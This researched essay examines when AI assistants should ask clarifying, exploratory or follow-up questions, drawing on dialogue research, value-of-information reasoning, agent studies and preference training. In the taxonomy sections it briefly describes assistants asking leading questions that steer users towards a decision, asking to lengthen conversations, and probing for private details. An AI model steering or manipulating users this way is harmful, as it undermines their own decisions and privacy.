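# When AI Assistants Should Ask Follow-Up Questions

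## The kinds of question an assistant asks

A follow-up question is any question or offer that an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, puts to its user on its own initiative. The assistant may ask what the user meant, ask the user to think something over, or end a reply by offering to do more. Some of these questions get information that the assistant needs, others mainly lengthen the conversation, and a few push the user towards a decision. The purpose of a question is often unclear from its wording.

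### Who steers the conversation

Conversational initiative is control over what the next turn is about. *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues* (Whittaker and Stenton, 1988) sorts the utterances of experts and clients into types and gives rules for who is in control after each type. Under these rules, whoever asks a question is in control, unless the question directly follows the other person's question or command.

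*Mixed Initiative in Dialogue* (Walker and Whittaker, 1990) applied these rules to 1,862 turns of human conversation. A financial adviser on a radio call-in show controlled 60% of the turns, and experts on a software support line controlled 51%. Experts telling apprentices how to assemble a plastic water pump controlled 91%. People seeking advice evidently expect to lead much of the conversation, unlike people following assembly instructions.

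The exception in the rule applies when an assistant asks a question in response to a command. If a user types "write me a business plan" and the assistant replies "for what kind of business?", the user still holds control. Control passes to the assistant if it asks a question after the user has only made a remark.

Users don't always follow the direction an assistant proposes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, about 825,000 turns, and used a language model to label who was steering the conversation. In 18.3% of turns, users took up a direction ChatGPT had proposed, and in 24.6% they passed over one. In the remaining turns, ChatGPT proposed nothing.

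### What an assistant can do instead of asking

An underspecified request leaves out information that the right reply depends on. The assistant can ask for it, but the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, lists other options: the assistant can state its assumptions, answer from an informed guess, or tell the user what further information would improve the reply (OpenAI, 2025). It can also combine these.

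In OpenAI's examples, whether the assistant should ask a question depends on the request. When a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and add that the user may have meant a different Rochester. Asking "New York or Minnesota?" first counts as a violation. When a user asks who is on the roster of the Giants, a name that several teams share, the assistant may ask which team the user means, and it shouldn't guess without context. When a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, the assistant should ask for details, because a generic card would be of little use.

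An assistant can also answer several readings of a request at once. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small model to list the possible interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. For example, in the database request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget might apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, so the model writes a query for each reading and the user picks one. This saves a round of conversation but becomes impractical when there are many readings. Saparina and Lapata allow for at most five, and suggest that a clarifying question may suit requests with more.

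An assistant can also state its assumptions when it writes code. In *AssumptionMiner* (2026), the model produces both the code and a structured list of the constraints and design decisions it inferred. The programmer can then correct the list instead of answering questions in advance.

Models have mostly picked one reading of an ambiguous question without saying so. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. The models typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, included a clarifying question in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions, and less often when they were also given relevant Wikipedia passages. Su and Cardie asked for direct answers in this part of the experiment, which probably lowered the rate of clarifying questions, and all ten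 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

### Four kinds of question, and one sentence that does two jobs

Suppose a user writes, "I'm thinking of quitting my job to open a bakery," but doesn't request anything. An assistant could reply without asking a question. It could set out the main risks of opening a food business, answer on a stated assumption ("assuming you have some savings and haven't signed a lease"), or write one paragraph for someone still deciding and another for someone who has decided.

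If the assistant does ask, it might write, "Do you want help deciding, or help planning the bakery?" This is a clarifying question, which means the assistant needs the answer to do what the user wants. The question is useful only if it leads to a better reply.

An exploratory question is meant to make the user examine reasons, assumptions or alternatives. An example is "What would have to happen in the first year for you to be glad you left?" The assistant could give good advice without the answer, but the user may gain from thinking about the question even if the assistant does nothing with the reply.

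A continuation offer is a closing question or offer that invites another turn. For example, after listing start-up costs, an assistant might add, "Would you like me to turn this into a monthly budget?" The assistant is asking only for permission to continue.

A leading question has wording that favours one answer, as in "Isn't it time you did something you love?" A user who says no appears to prefer a job they don't love.

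These labels describe functions, and one question can have more than one. "Shall I draft the resignation letter?" is in form a continuation offer, and a useful one for somebody who has decided to resign. But this user wrote that they were "thinking of" resigning. The offer carries a presupposition, something that a question treats as already true and that a direct answer accepts. Both "yes" and "no, I'll write it myself" accept that the user is resigning. To dispute that, the user has to set the question aside and say they haven't decided yet.

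*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (Chu-Carroll and Brown, 1997) distinguishes dialogue initiative, the lead in choosing what the conversation is focused on at the moment, from task initiative, the lead in developing the plan. An assistant that asks "help deciding, or help planning?" takes only the dialogue initiative. The assistant that offers to draft the letter takes both, because it has added a step to the plan that is hard to reverse.

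### A finer taxonomy

*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed classification of assistants' questions. It separates "curiosity-oriented" questions from the rest, using the term to describe observable behaviour and making no claim about a model's inner states. The table lists the twelve types in its scheme, with an invented bakery question for each.

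| Group | Type | What the question seeks | Bakery example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-oriented | Information-gap | Missing knowledge that would deepen understanding | "What would you need to know about the trade before deciding?" |
| | Causal-explanatory | Reasons or mechanisms | "What has made you think about leaving?" |
| | Exploratory-broadening | Further options or implications | "What other ways are there to bake for a living?" |
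| | Reflective-metacognitive | The user's own assumptions, evidence or doubts | "What are you assuming about the hours?" |
| | Perspective-taking | Another person's view | "How might your family see this?" |
| | Counterfactual-hypothetical | What would follow under changed conditions | "What if your employer let you go part-time?" |
| Other | Context request | Facts that the task requires | "Which city would it be in?" |
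| | Clarification repair | The meaning of unclear wording | "By a bakery, do you mean a shop or a stall?" |
| | Task management | Format, length or tone | "Do you want a table of pros and cons?" |
| | Engagement maintenance | A reason to keep talking | "Would you like me to continue?" |
| Problematic | Privacy probing | Sensitive personal details | "What is your exact bank balance?" |
| | Leading or steering | Agreement | "Isn't this clearly the right moment?" |

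The six curiosity-oriented types draw on psychology and education, mainly George Loewenstein's information-gap theory, which ties curiosity to noticing a gap in one's knowledge. Borah and colleagues also use research on how students learn by explaining things to themselves, and on tutoring programs that share control with the student. The four types in the middle group come from research on clarification and task-oriented dialogue, and from a study of how robots keep people engaged. For leading questions, they cite Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer's 1974 study of language and memory in accounts of car accidents.

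Roughly, context requests, clarification repair and task management are all clarifying questions, engagement maintenance is the continuation offer, and the curiosity-oriented types are exploratory. Information-gap questions fit least well. Borah and colleagues reserve that label for questions about a substantive gap in the user's topic or decision, rather than a detail the assistant needs before it can proceed. Many real questions are both. For example, asking the would-be baker about savings could serve either purpose.

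### Counting the questions

Borah and colleagues applied the scheme to four public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a chatbot service whose users knew that others would see their conversations. ShareGPT contains conversations that users chose to save through a browser extension, so it over-represents those they thought worth keeping. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers about twenty models, from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to small open models. In OASST1, people wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns, so it shows how humans ask questions when they play an assistant.

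A program split each reply into sentences and kept those with a question mark or a phrase such as "would you". It then removed obvious false matches, such as questions inside code or quiz items. Another language model, gpt-5-mini, checked whether each remaining candidate was really addressed to the user, given the user's previous message and the full reply. It assigned a group and a type to those that were. This check was needed because assistants write a lot of fiction and interview scripts, in which characters ask each other questions. Of about 310,000 candidates, the model kept about 235,000.

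Three annotators then checked a sample of 260 questions. They agreed with the judge on 87% of decisions about whether a question was real and 92% of decisions about whether it was curiosity-oriented. The kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance, were 0.80 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect. This agreement is good, but the check covered only part of the taxonomy. The annotators named a type only for curiosity-oriented questions, so nobody checked whether the judge could tell clarifying questions from continuation offers. The disagreements were mainly over sensitive, leading or confusing questions, so this method's counts of leading questions are not very reliable.

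| Collection | Real questions | Curiosity-oriented | Share of all candidates | Share of real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 50,989 | 19,755 | 26.2% | 38.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 159,918 | 33,938 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| ShareGPT | 21,462 | 6,190 | 22.0% | 28.8% |
| OASST1 | 3,116 | 876 | 23.7% | 28.1% |

In the study by Borah and colleagues, curiosity-oriented questions made up 21–39% of the questions that the assistant put to the user, so they were a minority but not rare. The paper calls them rare and reports their share as 17–28% of all questions. Its counts give 17–26%, and only if the total includes candidate questions that the judge discarded.

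These shares probably overstate how often assistants invite reflection. Most of the curiosity-oriented questions are information-gap, causal or exploratory-broadening questions, while reflective, perspective-taking and counterfactual questions are much rarer. The judge's printed instructions have a single "information request" type, defined as asking for facts needed to continue, and no separate information-gap type, so the boundary between a curious question and a routine one seems to depend on the judge's overall verdict. Each question also gets exactly one type, so an offer to draft a resignation letter would be counted as engagement maintenance or steering, but not both.

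The shares also don't measure how often assistants ask questions, since the denominator is questions, not replies. They don't describe current assistants either, because the named models are from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 era. The rates also differ a good deal between models. Behaviour has shifted since then. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% at the end of 2022 to almost 50% in January 2026.

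### Where the habit comes from

Part of the explanation is preference training, in which developers train a model towards replies that human or AI raters prefer. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the central step, in which developers build a second model to predict people's preferences and use its predictions as the reward the assistant learns to maximise. If raters like a confident answer better than a question, the assistant learns to answer. Su and Cardie suspect that this is why models that can recognise an ambiguous question rarely ask about it.

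A question is useful only if someone answers it, so training a model to ask good questions requires whole conversations. Because developers have limited access to people willing to hold these conversations, many use a simulated user, a language model that plays the user's part in training or testing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes assistants trained by reinforcement learning on such conversations, so the simulator's behavior affects how the assistant learns to behave.

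*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 real participants and found that the simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback. Simulated users can also be unable to change their minds. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that in τ-bench, a widely used test of assistants that operate software tools, the simulated user has an assigned goal, reveals its information gradually and stops only once the assistant has met the goal. A simulated user told to open a bakery would answer every question but never decide to stay in their current job instead.

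## When a question is worth its cost

Answering a clarifying question takes the user's time and attention, so an assistant should ask only if the answer is likely to improve its reply enough to justify that effort. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, expresses this as a numerical rule.

### The rule and a worked example

The value of a question is the expected improvement in the reply from learning the user's answer:

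*value of a question = expected value of the best reply after the answer − value of the best reply now*

The first term is an average over the answers the user might give, weighted by how likely each one is. The assistant should ask if the result exceeds the cost of asking. If several questions pass, it should ask the one whose result exceeds its cost by the most, then recalculate using the answer. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rule in this form for AI agents and identifies three factors that affect the decision: how ambiguous the request is, how bad a mistake would be, and how much effort the question demands.

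Suppose a user asks for the time of the last train to Newport, and there are two stations with that name, one in Wales and one in Essex. The assistant puts the probability that the user means Wales at 0.7 and Essex at 0.3. A right reply is worth 10 to the user and a wrong one 2. Answering for Wales without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If the assistant asks first, it will give the right reply, worth 10. The question is therefore worth at most 2.4, and the assistant should ask only if the burden of asking is less than that.

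The table changes one thing at a time.

| What changes | Best reply now | After asking | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.6 | 10 | 2.4 |
| The user mentioned Cardiff earlier, so Wales has probability 0.95 | 9.6 | 10 | 0.4 |
| The assistant is buying a non-refundable ticket, and a wrong one is worth −30 | −2 | 10 | 12 |
| The assistant can give both times in one reply, worth 8.5 | 8.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
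| The user is asking for a friend and has only a half chance of knowing which Newport | 7.6 | 8.8 | 1.2 |

With two readings and a user who knows the answer, the sum reduces to the probability of guessing wrong times the gap between a right and a wrong reply. In the first row that is 0.3 × 8. Buying the ticket widens the gap to 40 and makes the question five times as valuable, although the assistant is no less sure of what the user meant. This is why an assistant should usually ask before doing something it can't undo. (The figure of 12 assumes that the assistant must buy one ticket or the other. If it could buy nothing, at a value of 0, the question would be worth 10.)

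The last row concerns answerability, which is whether the user can answer the question. Assistants can easily overlook this, because the user may not know the answer even when the question is the right one to ask.

### Where the rule comes from

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut used the text of each message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

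Asking whether the user wants an appointment annoys them less than creating an unwanted one, but it is slower than creating a wanted one. The program should therefore ask only when the probability that the user wants an appointment falls between two thresholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that creating the appointment is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, that doing nothing is worth the reverse, and that asking is worth 0.8 either way. The program should then do nothing when the probability is below 0.2, ask between 0.2 and 0.8, and create the appointment above 0.8.

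The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is deep in another task, so the program should then require a higher probability that the user wants the action. LookOut also limited the disruption from a badly judged question. If the user ignored it, the program waited, longer if it had estimated that the user probably wanted help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. Horvitz calls this "doing less" but doing it correctly, and it is often a good substitute for a question.

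LookOut had only one question to ask. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) deals with choosing among many, using a related quantity called the expected value of perfect information. In the paper's example, someone on a forum wants help configuring Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the person can answer it and the answer will probably help. Asking for the make of their wifi card is useless. Asking whether they run one particular version, on one particular kernel and processor, is too specific, since the helper would learn very little from a "no".

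Rao and Daumé's model scores a question by multiplying the probability of each possible answer by how much that answer would improve the post, then adding up the results. They collected about 77,000 forum posts, trained the model on roughly 62,000 of them and tested it on 500 of the rest, each with ten candidate questions. In 27.7% of cases, the model's top choice was a question that at least one of two experts had called the best, compared with 25.2% for a similar network without this calculation and 17.5% for random choice. The gain is modest, and the neural models performed about equally once Rao and Daumé excluded the question that a forum member had actually asked. The formula only ranks questions. It doesn't subtract the value of replying now or the burden of asking, so it will rank a question first even when none is worth asking.

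### Informative questions can be worthless

A question has no value for the task if the assistant would give the same reply whatever the user answered. Asking the Newport traveller "Are you going alone?" would tell the assistant something about them, but the train leaves at the same time either way. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, builds on this idea by looking for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves.

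Many other methods instead reward questions for the information they provide. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, which estimates the value of a clarifying question, with two such methods on ambiguous factual questions. One picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most, and the other keeps asking until uncertainty falls far enough. With GPT-5.4-mini, these two came close to the first method's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions.

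Rewarding a model for drawing out information works better when nearly all the missing information matters. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) hid parts of a writing task from a small model and rewarded any question that drew out at least one hidden sentence, whether or not that sentence improved the finished text. The model's questions still raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.65, probably because the hidden material was the expert procedure and the required format, and because the model could ask at most five questions. The same reward would be much less safe in an ordinary conversation, where almost any personal question draws out something the assistant didn't know.

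Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a narrower reward, given for information about the user's goal, to train a model that asks questions. They added this model to an agent handling simulated customer-service requests. Without any questions, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks. With the untrained model, which asked an average of 4.2 questions per task, it completed 14.9%, so those questions clearly wasted the user's time. After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task and the agent completed 17.8%. That is about four more tasks out of 165 than with no questions, which is weak evidence that the trained model helps.

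### Comparing a question with its alternatives

The rule compares asking with the assistant's best alternative, which is often better than a bare guess. Suppose answering the Newport question costs the user 1. The assistant could also name the station it has assumed, as in "The last train to Newport in Wales is at 22:45", and let the user correct it. If a correction also costs 1, the options compare as follows.

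| Option | Worth to the user |
|---|---|
| Answer for Wales, with no chance of correction | 7.6 |
| Give both times | 8.5 |
| Answer for Wales, and the user catches half of the mistakes | 8.65 |
| Ask first | 9 |
| Answer for Wales, and the user catches every mistake | 9.7 |

The draft is better because the user has to answer a question every time, but has to correct a draft only when the assistant has guessed wrong. If the user can reliably correct the draft, then with these probabilities asking is better only when a correction takes more than about 3.3 times as much effort as an answer. OpenAI's advice to answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other Rochesters fits this calculation.

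Drafts have two weaknesses. The user may not notice the mistake, and asking is already better if the chance of noticing is 50%. The user also has to read the draft, and finding a wrong premise in a ten-page document takes much longer than answering one question about it. Drafting is safest when the draft is short and the assumption is visible.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included corrections in their calculation and tested whether a model used them. In one version of their task, the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, and in the other, a simulated user could correct it. Their method asked fewer questions when corrections were available, and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. All the other methods they compared asked more questions.

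In their second test, which had no corrections, an agent had to cook a meal for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, while a model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. However, both tests used simulated users, which don't get tired of correcting an assistant or overlook a mistake because they are in a hurry.

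### When to ask during a long task

Timing matters more for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions such as editing files or sending messages. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it discovers that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. They reason that an answer can only help with work the agent hasn't already based on a guess. If 60% of the eventual value depends on actions the agent has already taken and can't undo, an answer now is worth at most 40% of what it would have been worth at the start.

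To measure this, Gulati and colleagues gave agents 84 tasks with incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at different points in the run. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Task and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
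| Tool use, input data | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Code repair, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Code repair, input data | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The paper's results don't support its summary's claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none. In code repair, learning the goal at 90% of the run still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. The steep fall in the benefit of clarifying the goal comes from the tool-use tasks, which take only 6 to 20 actions, and from 18 combinations of task and model. On a third set of tasks, simulated office work, the agents failed so often that timing made little difference. Together, the results seem to show that early answers are usually better and that an agent should check the goal first, but not that late questions are useless.

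An agent can also ask too early. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot told to bring "the cup". The robot has to look around to discover that there are two red cups, a white one and two green ones. If there had been only one cup, asking about the colour would have been pointless. So an agent should first check whatever it can easily find out for itself, then ask about anything still unclear before acting on a guess.

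*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to ask all their questions before starting work. Its 100 software projects were adapted from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could inspect the files and question a simulated client for as long as it liked, but then had to write the software without further help. Asking questions raised the share of projects that passed every test from 6% to 49% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 5% to 39% for GLM-5.3 Flash. With the complete requirements from the start, the two models reached 75% and 71%.

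These figures measure the benefit of asking questions without accounting for the drawbacks. Li and colleagues deliberately left out essential requirements, told the agents to ask about them, and didn't penalize questions, whereas a real client would be less patient. Getting an answer also doesn't guarantee a correct reply, although the Newport example assumed it does. Depending on the model, agents misunderstood 2.8–6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

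Li and colleagues put the questions first because clients often can't stay available throughout a long project. Their records of the original jobs suggest that asking early is realistic. Of the requirements that clients revealed after their first request, an average of 69.2% came out in the first quarter of the conversation. Almost a third came out later, so an agent that can never return to the client will miss some.

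Asking several questions together saves the user from repeatedly dropping other work and recalling the project, but the assistant can't adapt its second question to the first answer. Questions can also be more useful together than separately. To book a restaurant table, an assistant needs both the city and the date, and either one is nearly useless without the other. An assistant that values each question separately might ask neither. The methods in Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. can make this mistake because they look only one question ahead.

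If the user is away, waiting for an answer may delay the work far longer than the question would take to answer. In another invented case, an agent reaches an ambiguous point at midnight, with two hours of work left, and the user returns at eight. If the agent waits, the user will find the job unfinished. If it continues with an interpretation that has a 0.7 probability of being right, the user will probably find the job done. If the interpretation is wrong, the user loses two hours of computing and some time spent checking. The agent should continue and record its assumption where the user will see it. Without that record, as *CONTRA* points out, later work may rest on the same mistake and make it steadily harder to correct. But if the next step is to email every customer, the agent should finish everything else and leave that step until morning.

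### How often coding agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This roughly fits the rule, since complex tasks leave more room for misunderstandings that take a lot of work to fix.

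In 35% of its stops, Claude Code offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 21% it asked for diagnostic information or test results. Vague or incomplete requests accounted for 13%, missing passwords or access for 12%, and approval before an action for 11%. Asking for a password is easy to justify because the agent can't continue without it. Offering a choice between approaches is worthwhile only if the user has a preference that the agent couldn't have guessed, and there were enough of these stops that some were probably unnecessary. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons, and acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions.

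Stopping to ask a question delays the work more when nobody is watching. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still at the screen. The longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Experienced users let the agent run without approving individual actions in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. An agent that asks a question half an hour into such a session may wait a long time for an answer.

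Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most actions are small steps like reading a file, but at this rate an agent that takes 100 actions will take nearly one irreversible action on average. An agent should therefore decide whether to ask based on the risk of its next step rather than the average risk of its work.

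Models also differ greatly in how often they ask questions. Gulati and colleagues tested three models, all now old, in 100 office-task sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, they typically waited until almost halfway through the run. Claude asked less often than GPT-5.2 but succeeded more often (11% against 3%). This doesn't show that Claude's questions were better, because the two models differ in too many other ways.

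### Where the estimates go wrong

An assistant has to estimate every number in the rule, and an overconfident assistant will ask too few questions. If it puts the probability of Wales at 0.95 when the evidence supports only 0.7, it will value the question at 0.4 instead of 2.4 and wrongly skip it.

Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged their own uncertainty reasonably well when guessing animals, but less well when diagnosing diseases from conversations between doctors and patients, where mistakes matter much more. In a game that mixed the two tasks, they compared the rule with simpler policies, such as asking a fixed number of questions, each tuned to do as well as possible. At a cost of 0.05 per question, the rule scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, which is worse than the 0 an agent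 would score by never asking. With accurate estimates, the rule should on average do at least as well as never asking, so the most likely explanation is that the model overestimated how much it would learn.

More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason longer before deciding whether to ask, without giving it their decision rule. It asked for very little clarification at the higher reasoning settings, and its answers didn't consistently improve. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of checking whether it had understood the question.

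Even with better probabilities, an assistant can only weigh the readings it has thought of. In the factual task, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues uses five possible intentions at a time. If the user's real intention isn't among them, the calculation assigns no value to a question that would reveal it. An open question such as "What is this for?" may therefore be more useful than the calculation indicates, because the answer can be something the assistant hadn't thought of.

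The burden of asking is even less certain than the benefit. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question. In their factual task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't penalize messages, including questions, that stay within a word limit. Neither group measured the burden on real people, which probably grows with each question and certainly depends on what the user is doing at the time. Questions can also draw out medical or other private details, which Dong and colleagues name as a risk but leave out of their formula. LookOut dealt with the uncertainty by letting users set the thresholds themselves.

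The rule also doesn't specify whose benefit counts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that the assistant and the user share one measure of success, but a company that wants longer sessions might count an extra turn as a gain. If an agent sends a confidential price list to the wrong customers, much of the harm falls on people outside the conversation. An impatient user may be happy to take that risk, so considering only the user's wishes would lead to too few questions.

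### Questions that help the user think

The rule doesn't count the benefit of exploratory questions, such as asking the would-be baker what would make them glad they left their job. The obvious fix is to count a question's effect on the user's own thinking as well as the improvement in the reply, and ask whether the total exceeds the cost. The effect on the user's thinking can be negative, for example when a leading question pushes them towards a worse decision.

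The amendment makes the rule easier to abuse. Developers can check whether a clarifying question improved a reply by comparing replies with and without the user's answer, but this comparison doesn't show whether a question improved the user's thinking. Almost any question could therefore be justified by claiming that it made the user reflect. Developers need separate evidence of that benefit, such as whether the user then raised a new consideration.

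More fundamentally, the calculation assumes that the user has a fixed intention that the assistant can't see. That is reasonable for the traveller, who knows which Newport they are going to. But the would-be baker may not have decided what they want, and a question may change what they end up wanting. In that case, there is no fixed goal for judging whether the question improved the reply.

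## How training determines when a model asks

Whether an assistant asks a question depends mostly on habits it acquired in training, rather than on a calculation of the question's value before each reply. The usual form of preference training favours guessing over asking.

### Why a guess wins on sight

Raters typically read a conversation up to the user's latest message, then compare candidates for the next reply. They don't see what happens afterwards. This puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because their benefit comes only in the reply after the user's answer.

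Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a week in Georgia in January, and there is a 60% chance that they mean the American state and a 40% chance that they mean the country. One candidate reply is a list for the state with no caveats, and the other is "The state or the country?" A rater who scores the replies on first reading gives the list 6 out of 10 and the question 3.

If the conversation runs for one more turn, guessing produces a list worth 8 when the guess is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6. Asking leads to a list worth 9, slightly more than a correct guess, because the user also mentions in their answer that they are going skiing.

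| Reply | Rating on sight | Average worth one turn later |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 6 | 5.6 |
| Question | 3 | 9 |

The preference reverses, even with a 2-point deduction for making the user answer. The rater scored the guess about correctly, so nearly all of the error is in the score for the question. A model will learn to guess from the first column and to ask from the second.

Real preference data show some of this bias. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, examined UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of replies rated by an AI model. The assistant asked a question of some kind in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The researchers also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on this data and checked whether it asked questions and acknowledged what the other person had said at the same points as people do. It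 matched people less closely as preference training went on, while earlier training on example conversations had no clear effect.

Clarifying questions already made up less than 1% of the model's turns before preference training, and they stayed below 1% afterward. Requests for elaboration fell from 20% to 16%.

The same paper is better known for comparing people with GPT-3.5. Shaikh and colleagues took human conversations about emotional support, language lessons and charity donations, and had GPT-3.5 write the next turn for the supporter, teacher or fundraiser. Its turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain an act that establishes shared understanding, such as a question or an acknowledgement like "I see". In the emotional support conversations, people asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and GPT-3.5 never did.

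*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat and found that the assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and the users in 6% of theirs. The paper presents this as a gap between AI and humans, but users and assistants have different roles. In a third set of conversations, people playing the assistant, mostly to make bookings, also asked for clarification in 2% of turns. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but 2% isn't obviously too low.

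More worryingly, users had to rephrase or correct things more often with AI assistants than with human ones. Restatements made up 5% of users' turns with AI assistants and 4% with human ones, while corrections made up 18% and 3%. These problems also tended to continue. On ChatGPT, 12% of users' first turns were of this kind, and after one such turn, the next had a 30% chance of being another.

The 2025 paper also introduces RIFTS, a test of 1,740 real opening messages. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, worse than the 33% expected by chance. They scored 96% on messages that needed no question and 2% on the rest. So these models, all now old, hardly ever opened with a question.

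It is less certain whether they should have asked. The labels come from a model that uses only the opening message to predict how a user will continue, and its predictions are only modestly better than chance. Shaikh and colleagues kept the cases where its prediction was correct and most confident, but one of the messages labeled as needing a clarifying question is "What causes tailbone pain?", and a list of common causes would be a good reply to that.

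### Labelling a question by where it leads

The obvious remedy is to rate the question later, as Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) do in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*.

1. The model writes several candidate replies to a request, some of them direct answers and some clarifying questions.
2. Several users, who may each mean something different by the request, answer each clarifying question.
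3. The model uses each answer to write a final reply.
4. The score of a candidate is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

For example, suppose three people ask "When did *Dune* come out?" One means the 1965 novel, one the 1984 film and one the 2021 film. Answering "2021" satisfies one of them. Asking "The book or a film?" probably satisfies two, since the model still has to guess which film. Asking "The novel, the 1984 film or the 2021 film?" satisfies all three. The model therefore learns from the labels which question to ask as well as whether to ask.

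Zhang and colleagues used simulated users instead of people for this labelling. They took questions typed into Google that several annotators had answered, and treated each distinct answer as a different user's intention. They first trained three small models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma, with 7 or 8 billion parameters) to imitate examples of clarifying questions. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more probable and the rejected one less probable, without a separate reward model.

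The main baseline used the same candidate questions but ranked them with a reward model trained on 3.8 million ordinary single-turn preferences. The scores below combine the share of expected answers a system found with the share of its answers that were right.

| Base model | No preference training | Single-turn ranking | Ranking one turn later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
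| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Since only the ranking differs between the last two columns, this is fairly clean evidence that looking one turn ahead produces better questions.

But these models always asked. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that could either ask or answer. With Llama 2, it asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, only slightly better than the 23.4 from choosing at random at the same rate. The method seems to have taught the models how to choose questions much better than when to ask them.

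Asking clarifying questions raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions that had only one meaning. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user, which knew the correct answer, gave hints. A filter removed replies that contained the answer, but hints could still get through. Someone who asks Google a factual question usually can't give such hints.

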